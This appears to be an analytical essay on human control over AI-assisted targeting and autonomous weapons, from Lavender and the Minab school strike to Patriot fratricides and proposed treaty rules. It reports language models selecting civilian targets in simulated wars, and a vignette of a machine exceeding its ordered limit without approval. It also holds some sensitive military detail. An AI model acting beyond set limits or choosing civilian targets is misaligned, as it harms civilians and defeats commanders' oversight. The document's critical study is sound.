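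Central Command counted 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and the White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days. Such numbers are not enough to show that nobody could have checked the targets, although critics often infer this. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each, and staffs had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets long before. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure, and the Pentagon hasn't given one either.

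On the first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians dead, 120 of them children, while Klare reports more than 170 deaths. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes there and in a strike at Lamerd, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had not released its findings by late November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also put off a related intelligence review.

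It is unclear what software contributed to the strike. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. The assessment also found, in Klare's account, that the building was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime".

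The two explanations are less opposed than they sound. If the map was out of date, any program that read it, or a clerk with a paper file, would have confidently proposed the school as a target. Human approval is supposed to catch this kind of mistake, but a reviewer who found the same map in the target's file would have learned nothing new from it, however long the review took. A recent photograph of the playground might have revealed the error.

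### Why people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It can develop from sensible behaviour. B. said that officers checked Lavender's choices at first but stopped because the program kept "getting it right". Someone who checks 20 names from a list with a 10% error rate will find 18 of them correct on average, and each correct name makes the next check seem less worthwhile. The reviewer may never hear about the mistakes, because if nobody investigates after a strike, a civilian whom the army killed by mistake stays in its records as a militant.

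People also tend to think of software as more neutral than a colleague, as Human Rights Watch points out, and they rely on it more when superiors want many targets quickly. But people sometimes show what psychologists call algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people trust AI advice too much or too little in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Responses also depended on how hard the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.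 The experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not train anyone, so it cannot establish whether a short introductory course on AI would be worse for soldiers than no training or longer training.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments with more than 500 people, participants had to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to fire, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed themselves in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell well below what they had managed alone. Participants had formed their own view before hearing the robot's, whereas an officer who opens a ready-made target file has not yet formed one.

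These participants were members of the public. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested professionals in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. The sample is small, but the result is worrying because these doctors had expertise and training in AI, and no one was pressing them for more diagnoses.

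In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI beforehand caught more errors than those who liked it.

None of these experiments tested targeting officers on real intelligence files, and the stakes were trivial compared with a bombing. Fear of killing a child might make a reviewer more careful than the volunteers were, but that fear might weaken by the fortieth file of the day. The experiments do show that a person in the loop, even a skilled one who has formed an independent first impression, can still accept bad advice.

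### What a language model might propose

Reviewers matter more if the proposals they review are often bad. In 2025, Drinkall tested whether language models often make bad proposals by having GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 fight simulated air wars. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model. In each of 14 turns, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from sending messages to bombing. Countries could strike military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, or purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in settings labelled the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and changed nothing else between settings.

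| Model | Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets per simulation | Dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a notional death toll, averaged from three real attacks of that kind. Across the models, the average toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The setting made little difference. The choice of model mattered more, but with so few simulations, the only statistically clear gap was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, in the number of civilian targets.

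Newer models have since replaced all three, and Drinkall tested them as sold to the public, without any military training, so the rates are weak evidence about the models an army would field today. The method is more useful than the rates, because a buyer could run it on every candidate model before signing a contract.

The benchmark also tests only whether a model chooses civilian targets that are correctly labelled, such as a hospital listed as a hospital. A human reviewer would probably spot such a choice at once if still paying attention, but attention may lapse because these choices are rare. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make at most 252 actions, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about once in every 73 possible actions. At Minab, the label itself was wrong, so even a model that always followed the law would have made the same mistake.

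### Searching a million people

Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people live in a territory and 10,000 of them are fighters. A system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else, so it classifies 98.9% of the population correctly. Reviewers then look at each flagged person and reject half of the civilians and a tenth of the fighters.

| Stage | Fighters | Civilians | Civilian share |
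|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 | 990,000 | 99% |
| Flagged by the system | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| Approved by reviewers | 8,100 | 4,950 | 38% |

More than half of the flagged people are civilians because civilians outnumber fighters 99 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians flags more people than a high success rate among fighters. People tend to neglect the base rate, which here is the share of fighters in the population. A reviewer told that the system wrongly flags only 1% of civilians can easily conclude that 1% of the names on the list are wrong.

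The reviewers in this example refuse 5,850 of the 18,900 names, or 31%. An inspector who saw that figure would probably be reassured, but 38% of the people the reviewers approve are civilians.

The refusal rate can mislead in another way. Suppose that all the fighters are men and half of the wrongly flagged civilians are women. A clerk who rejects every woman and approves every man, which is the check B. described, leaves 4,950 civilians on the list, the same number as the reviewers, and removes no fighters. The clerk's results are slightly better than the reviewers', even though the clerk has not considered whether any of the men is a fighter.

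The list also gets worse as a war goes on. If only 2,000 fighters remain among the million and the army runs the same system again, it will flag 1,800 of them and 9,980 civilians, so about 85% of the names will be wrong. An army that presses its analysts for a steady supply of targets as fighters become fewer is therefore asking them to approve lists with a growing share of civilians.

Lavender's reported record looks very good by this standard. If only 3,700 of its 37,000 names were wrong, the program mistakenly flagged about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents, compared with one in 100 in the example. Very rich surveillance data may make that possible, but an error rate this low is also a reason to want to see the internal test.

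### Can these systems protect civilians?

People without AI also make serious targeting errors, and some officers trust the software more than they trust one another. B. said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier still grieving for a friend killed that week. This view deserves serious consideration because revenge does not motivate a program, and an army can measure a program's errors and correct them in every headquarters at once, which it cannot do with a thousand angry analysts. But people also chose the threshold and the number of civilians they would accept killing to kill a junior militant, and by the officers' own accounts those choices were not dispassionate. A Human Rights Watch researcher makes this point in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*.

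The Israeli military says that another of its systems, the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, has helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics call the system unproven at best, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). To prove that the Gospel reduces civilian casualties, the army would have to count the civilians killed in strikes with and without it, against similar targets and under the same limits on civilian deaths. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, lists a lack of assessment after operations among the complaints about Israel's use of these tools. Without such assessments, the army cannot prove its claim, and critics would find it hard to disprove.

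RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more precise but finds that Israel's use of it in Gaza has been "more about speed than accuracy". If a program halves the work of investigating a target, a commander can investigate each target twice as thoroughly or strike twice as many. The officers' accounts leave little doubt that the army chose to strike more targets.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks AI's potential to help is real and mostly unused. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he expects AI that merely copies existing tasks to make the same errors faster. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. For example, a simple program could compare every building on a target list with recent satellite images and put those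 that have changed since the last map update at the top of an analyst's queue. It would have had a fair chance of flagging the school at Minab.

So the case for these systems is plausible, and it is strong for tools used to find reasons not to strike. For tools that produce targets, the public evidence of better protection consists largely of claims by the armies that use them.

### What a real review needs

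Rosa Villar, a researcher in international law at Aberdeen, is the most sceptical that reviewers still decide. She argues in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that when a system proposes finished targets, its operators lack the context to judge whether a target is lawful, so their approval cannot count as human judgement. In her view, a system that only displays information leaves that judgement intact. Her example is a civilian who loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A score built from months of phone data cannot establish whether that person is taking part at the time of an attack.

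This is right about B.'s 20 seconds but too strong as a general rule. An army could give the reviewer the raw intelligence, a live video feed and a morning to study them. A reviewer who uses them to work out what the targeted person is doing has exercised judgement, whoever or whatever first suggested the name. Villar's distinction is also hard to maintain in practice, because a map that shows some vehicles in red already comes close to recommending them as targets.

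Time is the easiest of these things to supply. In the example of a million people, 100 analysts spending half an hour on each of the 18,900 names would finish in about 12 working days, a short delay in a campaign that lasts months. A half-hour review would be too slow for a launcher that will move in ten minutes, but few of the people on such a list are about to fire a weapon, especially if they are asleep at home.

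Independent information is harder to provide, and more time does not replace it. The reviewer needs at least one source that the system did not use, and should see it before the system's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) tested the effect of this order by asking participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgement. With little extra work, a targeting staff could have an analyst assess the file without seeing the system's score, then compare the assessment with the score. The robot experiment suggests that the analyst might still defer to the score after seeing it, so the first assessment should be recorded and a second person should settle any disagreement.

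Reviewers must also be able to refuse without punishment or extra work. B. said superiors demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". The labelling experiment shows that even a little extra work per objection makes people let errors through. An army could require at least as much written justification for approving a target as for refusing it. It could also stop judging analysts by the number of targets they produce.

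An army can test whether this review works. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could similarly plant the names of known civilians among its files, with a safeguard to remove them before any strike. If reviewers refused 100 of 200 planted names, their commander would know that they catch about half of such errors, give or take seven percentage points, and could slow the reviews down until they caught more.

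Planted names test only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of. No one would have planted a school that every map showed as part of a base. An army discovers that kind of error by sending someone to find out whom it killed. This is why Lewis thinks the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" rather than in whether a person or a machine gave it.

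## Can a person step in once the weapon is acting?

An analyst can spend half an hour on a name, but a ship's crew facing incoming missiles has about a minute. To control a weapon at this last stage, a person must approve the shot, veto it, call the weapon back or switch it off. All of these take time, and most need a working link to the weapon.

### A gun that needs no operator

Phalanx, the ship's gun that the United Kingdom cited in Geneva, has been at sea since 1980. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it uses its own radar and computer to search for and detect objects, evaluate whether they are threats, track them, fire at them and check whether they are still coming. Nobody has to do anything between the first detection and the last round. The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, which would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds, so a burst at the wrong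 object also uses up part of the ship's last defence.

The crew makes its choices earlier, as with other limits set before launch. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes this process on ships with Aegis, a larger American combat system. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of automatic behaviour for the captain to activate. The newest Phalanx also has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it, according to the manufacturer RTX's page *Last line of defense*. This is most useful against boats and helicopters, which are slower than missiles and more likely to be harmless.

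Navies accept the automatic mode mainly because a person could not react in time. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a U.S. Navy article, describes such guns as a last protection when a threat is seconds from impact, with responses that "exceed human reaction times". The mode is also easier to accept because, as Sari points out, armed forces have so far mostly used these systems against enemy missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Automatically shooting down an anti-ship missile, which has no crew, raises little of the moral objection to machines that kill people.

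The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts operator-supervised weapons from its extra senior review if they defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and select only objects as targets. The exemption is based on the assumption that a supervising operator adds some control, but how much depends on how many seconds the operator has to step in.

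### A budget of eighty seconds

In a hypothetical case, a ship's radar detects a missile 24 km away, flying at 300 m/s, so it will hit in 80 seconds. The ship's system needs 15 seconds to track and classify the missile, and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it. That leaves 35 seconds for a person to decide. If ten missiles arrive together and one officer judges them one at a time, the officer has 3.5 seconds for each.

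The margin disappears quickly if the missile is faster or the radar picks it up later. The table keeps the 45 seconds of machine time fixed.

| Missile | Time to impact | Left for a person | Each, if ten arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, detected at 24 km | 80 s | 35 s | 3.5 s |
| 300 m/s, detected at 15 km | 50 s | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| 600 m/s, detected at 24 km | 40 s | none | none |

An officer with 35 seconds to judge ten tracks has 3.5 seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to check the track against known flights in the area. The officer would do better to spend all 35 seconds on one decision about the whole raid, such as engaging everything fast and low on a certain bearing. But that order applies to a category, so if one of the ten tracks is a friendly jet coming home, the order covers it too.

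The officer has only a few seconds to decide. If the interceptor needs the officer's approval to launch, the missile gets through when the officer is too slow. If the officer has a veto instead, the interceptor launches unless the officer stops it in time, whatever the track turns out to be. Captains under attack understandably prefer the veto.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs a committee of scientists opposed to autonomous weapons, thinks it is unacceptable anywhere to give a person only a short time to veto an attack. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* ranks five levels of control, from a commander who deliberates about a target with full knowledge of the area down to a weapon that selects and strikes alone, and places the short veto fourth. Sharkey argues that people under time pressure suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence, and that an attack which proceeds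 unless somebody objects reverses the law's presumption in favour of civilians. That presumption protects nobody when the target is a real missile, so his objection applies when an aircraft has been mistaken for one.

### The Patriot accidents

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

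A British board of inquiry examined the first loss, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary in 2004. The battery's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its own equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their drills had concentrated on generic threats and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the full picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

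The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about the Patriot force in 2005. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It also reported about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged. At that ratio, even a very small misclassification rate will eventually cause the system to display a friendly aircraft as a missile. The panel recommended more operator involvement, with new displays, software and training to support it.

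Sharkey cites the two losses as examples of what happens when a person has only a short time to veto an attack. The British summary does not quite fit that account, because it describes a crew that chose to launch. The launch needed a person's approval, and the soldiers had almost twice as long as the officer in the invented example. They lacked a second source of information and any practice in doubting the first. A few extra seconds might have saved the Tornado, but only because the track was about to change.

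Forces still shoot down friendly aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) lists three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences hit in March 2026, an F/A-18 that the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down in December 2024, and an F-16 that another American aircraft brought down on 4 December 2026. These cases show that identifying aircraft in crowded airspace remains difficult, whether a person or a machine does it, although they do not show that automation was to blame.

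### From operator to supervisor

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) is the fullest study of how automation has affected air-defence crews. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world and examined four kinds of system that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, including the Patriot. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, and diplomats debating autonomous weapons have generally treated them as unproblematic.

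Bode and Watts disagree. They found that as designers automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have nothing to do for hours and then have seconds to detect an error in a process that nobody can follow at full speed. Each step engineers took towards this arrangement looked reasonable at the time. Feldman and colleagues expect the same shift in other weapons, with success steadily reducing the person's role, first to supervision and finally to that of "killswitch operator".

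Bode and Watts think the practice has also created an unspoken norm. Armed forces that have run such systems for decades come to regard the reduced role as normal, and the negotiators in Geneva inherit that standard without discussing it. They argue that real control over a particular attack requires an operator who understands how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, knows the situation outside, and can question the machine's output and abort the attack. They consider training necessary but not sufficient, and they want these conditions in a treaty.

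Bode and Watts also hold that control at the moment of use is decisive, more than anything people did during development. This directly challenges the stage-neutral position, but the evidence supports it only partly. Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because the systems had failed, so the cases cannot show how often supervision works or whether older, more manual systems did better. One of the failures counts against their view. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

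Operators who cannot question a track do not control the engagement, even if they hold the firing key. The finding about where control must sit is weaker, because the Tornado's crew might also have survived if engineers had written narrower rules for classifying missiles or if the battery had waited for its communications equipment.

### Calling a weapon back

The "kill switch" that people often propose as a solution can mean several devices. These may let an operator abort one attack, recall the weapon, or shut down the whole system, or they may make the weapon break off an attack by itself.

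An abort command works only if it arrives early enough for the weapon to steer away. Suppose a loitering munition dives from 500 m away at 50 m/s, so it hits after 10 seconds. If a child walks into view, the operator needs 2 seconds to notice and 1 second to press the abort button. The command takes half a second to reach the munition, which needs another 3 seconds to steer clear. These steps take 6.5 seconds in total, so the operator can save the child only if the child appears in the first 3.5 seconds of the dive. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise an abort button that works throughout the attack, even though it cannot save anyone who first appears in the last 6.5 seconds.

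The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. Its principles for military AI also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Operators can use that ability only if they notice the behaviour, and when a Patriot classifies an aircraft as a missile, the system appears to its crew to be working normally.

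A weapon that can break off its own attack does not need a communications link or an attentive operator to do so. The directive already requires a weapon that cannot keep to its commander's limits to break off or query the operator. The Harpy's manufacturer, cited by Sari, says the munition abandons its attack if the target radar goes silent before impact. This rule is workable because it depends only on whether the radar is emitting, which the Harpy's sensor can detect.

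Such a rule is harder to write for civilians. Sari argues that commanders cannot finish verifying a target or weighing civilian harm until the weapon has selected a particular object. He sees three ways to meet these duties after launch. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack. The weapon's software can make the legal assessment, which today's AI cannot do well enough. Or programmers can make the weapon disengage as soon as it detects any risk to civilians or their property, which he thinks would severely limit its usefulness.

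That last option deserves more credit than its military drawbacks suggest, because recognising that a person or civilian vehicle is present is simpler than judging whether civilian deaths would be excessive. However, an enemy who learned the rule could protect its launchers by parking a bus beside each one. The rule also depends on the weapon's sensor, which will not detect people indoors.

### The last stretch of a drone's flight

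In Ukraine, operators usually lose the chance to intervene because of jamming, whether or not they would have had time to act. A small attack drone sends its pilot video by radio. Jammers near the target tend to break that link just before impact, as does the ground when the drone flies low. Machine guidance lets the drone continue its attack without the link. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and a program on the drone finds it in each new frame and steers towards it without further orders.

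By then a person has chosen the area, the time and the target, and the machine only pursues it. According to Tan, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, worked in much this way: they could keep following a selected target after losing the data link, and the operator gave up control only for the final dive.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which quadcopter drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia, went a little further. Tan reports that operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. People chose the airfields, the day and the groups of targets, but the software could affect which object within a group a drone hit. The risk to civilians is fairly low on a military airfield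 but would be much higher if the same software were used over a street.

In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator in areas where jamming blocks radio control. A person would then have chosen at most where to send it and what kind of target it should look for. Both designs let the weapon keep working when its radio link breaks, so an army could move from one to the other through a software update and describe both as protection against jamming.

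The distance flown without a link also matters. At 25 m/s, a drone covers the last 500 m in 20 seconds. If jamming starts 5 km out, the drone flies unsupervised for 200 seconds, and a lorry at 40 km/h can travel more than 2 km in that time. The program may also lose the object behind smoke and lock onto a similar one. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging targets after communications failed, unless an authorised operator had already selected those targets. That rule is sensible for last-stage guidance too, so a drone that loses its assigned target should crash in a field instead of finding another.

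### Does the side that waits lose?

Many of these designs are based on an argument about speed. If two forces have similar sensors and weapons, the first side to find the other, choose a target and fire destroys the other's launchers before their crews can use them. By this argument, a side whose officers approve every shot will be slower and lose to a side whose officers do not.

The argument for removing human approval gets stronger as the machines get faster. If finding and striking a target takes 60 seconds and approval adds 20, approval takes up a quarter of the total time. If better software cuts the machine's part to 5 seconds, the same approval takes up four-fifths of the total, which makes it the obvious step to remove.

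Feldman and colleagues compare this with unarmed combat. Fighters first circle and assess each other, which leaves time for thought. Once they exchange blows, they rely on trained reflexes, because stopping to think would get them hit. By analogy, people would help machines with the assessment but stay out of the exchange, and eventually even the assessment would become too fast for them. Feldman and colleagues expect people's role to shrink unless a treaty prevents it. They apply the comparison only to evenly matched opponents and don't present this outcome as good news.

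The speed argument is strongest for a ship under missile attack, because the enemy determines how much time there is to respond. Even then, the argument covers only the harm from waiting when an attack is real, not the harm from firing when it isn't.

As a rough calculation, suppose that waiting for an officer's approval loses a ship in one real attack out of ten, that the officer catches half of all false alarms, and that losing the ship is as bad as shooting down an airliner. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, waiting prevents 0.5 × (1 − *p*) disasters per alarm and causes 0.1 × *p*. Waiting therefore prevents more disasters than it causes when *p* is below about 83%.

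| Situation | Chance the alarm is real | Disasters prevented per 1,000 alarms | Disasters caused per 1,000 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile attack | 99% | 5 | 99 |
| Break-even | 83% | 83 | 83 |
| Tense stand-off, no war yet | 5% | 475 | 5 |

The navy is right to let the system fire in the heavy attack, but automatic fire would be reckless in the stand-off. The danger there is greater than the table shows, because a wrongful attack could start a war. Waiting also helps less if the officer defers to the screen. If the officer catches only one false alarm in twenty, waiting is worthwhile only when fewer than a third of alarms are real. Automation bias therefore strengthens the argument for speed, because waiting delays the response and prevents few mistakes.

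Raska worries most about the stand-off. He argues that AI-driven OODA loops take away the time in which people reflect, judge proportionality and contain escalation. An enemy can make this worse by feeding false data into the orientation stage, causing a force to hit the wrong targets or escalate without meaning to. He thinks commanders will need to question and override the software, and that systems built for speed put this ability at risk. In the calculation, such deception lowers *p* at a moment the enemy chooses. If a force has removed its pause, its opponent can also expect a convincing fake to draw fire.

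Raska calls the full AI-driven loop largely theoretical for now, so his warnings are forecasts, as is the prediction that the slower side must lose. The history he recounts gives a reason to doubt that prediction, because over Vietnam better judgement about when and how to fire helped American pilots more than firing faster. Their advanced missiles seldom worked, and one type had a success rate below 12%. The US Navy's results improved dramatically after it began realistic combat training at its Top Gun school in 1969.

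Removing human approval to gain speed also creates a collective action problem. Only relative speed matters, according to the Marine Corps manual, so if both sides remove approval, neither gains an advantage and both face more false alarms. Each would be better off if both kept a person in place, but neither can easily see whether the other has done so, because the difference may be a software setting. The speed argument is therefore a better argument for a treaty than against human control, provided somebody can find a way to check compliance.

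### Command in place of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) accepts much of the case for speed and proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". The paper takes the term from Kate Devitt but bases it on mission command, the doctrine under which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve the purpose. Under the proposal, the subordinate would sometimes be a machine.

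They give three main reasons. Control in the usual sense requires a person to watch and be able to intervene, which gives the enemy a radio link to jam or exploit. This supervision also removes the speed that made the machine attractive. Finally, armed forces already assign responsibility through command, so a standard based on command would fit their existing accountability procedures.

In their worked example, a soldier is badly wounded, helicopters cannot come, and the commander sends the casualty to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes and lists the risks of each. The commander picks the partly concealed one and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request, but the message fails in a communications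 dead zone, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, the quality expected of a good junior officer under mission command. That is a reasonable account of the rescue, since the soldier might have died if the vehicle had waited for permission, and a slightly longer drive harmed no one. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when no one could stop it, and that is a different matter for a weapon. If a munition ordered to search 5 km² detects a promising lorry just outside that area, doing nothing usually means a missed target, while acting may kill people whom no commander had considered. The existing American rule, that a weapon unable to stay within its limits must stop or request operator input, suits that case better.

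The evidence for the proposal is also thin. Another author had earlier judged that machines could follow a commander's intent only in some contexts. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that they can, without that qualification, based partly on their fictional vignette. They concede that mutual trust between commander and machine is impossible and substitute one-way confidence.

Parts of the idea would still improve practice. The vehicle repeats its orders back before it leaves, so the commander can catch a misunderstanding. The order states which changes need a person's decision, and the vehicle messages the commander when it slows down or has to leave its route. An army could require all of this for armed machines, and could also require a weapon to hold fire if it reaches a limit and cannot contact anyone.

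## Should the point of control depend on the weapon and the setting?

Navies have good reasons to let a gun fire by itself at an incoming missile, but those reasons do not apply to a munition that spends hours looking for lorries. Some writers and governments conclude that no single stage of the decision cycle is the right point of human control for every weapon. They would decide how much a person must do, and when, for each combination of weapon, target and place.

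Supporters of the stage-neutral position also hold that no single stage suits all weapons, but they can leave the timing of control to each commander. A graded rule sets the timing in advance. For example, it might accept a human veto over a gun in mid-ocean but require a person to choose the target before any strike in a town.

### Five levels of control

A rule that varies human control by weapon and setting needs a scale of control levels, and Sharkey adapted his from research on how people supervise machinery. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrowed it with small changes in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* but reached more permissive conclusions. Both are Italian academics on the committee that Sharkey chairs, so they share most of his worries.

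| Level of control | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Meets the default rule |
| Choice from suggestions | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable with enough time to deliberate | Meets the default rule |
| Approval | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets planned in advance, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
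| Veto | Software selects and attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| No further human part | Software selects and attacks within goals set earlier | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases his judgments on the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation, which stress or hurry easily disrupts. When people think automatically, they build a story from whatever is in view. An operator who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. An operator may also mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter if they don't look around and notice the wolf that is after his goats.

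Approval is a weak form of control because the operator sees the machine's answer first. Sharkey cites a study in which M. L. Cummings tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. Choosing from several suggestions avoids this problem only if the operator compares them, and Sharkey warns that people tend to take whatever is at the top of a ranked list. He does not consider where the suggestions come from. If they all come from the same out-of-date map, comparing them gives the operator no better chance of noticing the error.

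He also sets five conditions for an acceptable attack. When starting the attack, the commander or operator should fully understand the situation in the target area, be able to notice and respond to any changes since planning, and take an active mental part in it. They must also have enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm might follow, and they must have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

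A drone pilot with a working link who has watched an isolated building for an hour might meet all five conditions. An artillery crew cannot meet the last one, and few commanders in any war have fully understood the situation in a target area. The conditions describe control at its best well, but as a legal minimum they would prohibit much of what armies already do lawfully.

### A strict rule with agreed exceptions

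Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three purposes that any adequate level of human control must achieve. A person should stop a weapon from breaking the law of war when it malfunctions or makes a mistake. Someone must be answerable for the attack. And decisions affecting people's lives, bodies or property should belong to a moral agent, which a machine is not.

They doubt that any single formula for human control can suit every weapon. They find the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack, too permissive. It helps little with targets of opportunity, which nobody knew about during planning. It also leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, which they find deeply problematic among civilians. At the other extreme, some proposals would apply the same strict procedure to a weapon that hunts for targets in a city and to a battery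 that shoots down rockets, although milder control might be enough for the battery.

The criticism of the Dutch approach is weaker when planners set tight limits on area and time. But newer versions of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours, and a rule that requires only that people plan the attack treats a nine-hour search the same as a fifteen-minute one.

In Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, a person must choose the target, with or without suggestions from software. Governments could relax this requirement only by international agreement and only for defined cases, each written as an if–then rule. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part states the level of control. For example, a rule might say that if a gun defends a crewed ship against missiles, then a person must supervise it and be able to stop it. They would consider exceptions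 for the ship-mounted Phalanx gun and for two land-based defences against rockets and shells, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they are reasons for stricter control.

A treaty's default rule matters most for weapons that nobody has built yet. If the treaty lists only forbidden uses, a new weapon stays lawful until governments agree to restrict it, which may take a decade. Under a strict default, the weapon would be restricted until they agreed on an exception, which could take just as long. Military powers would resist a strict default because of this delay and because a rival could block an exception for their air defences. States might overcome this resistance by agreeing on the default and the first exceptions together.

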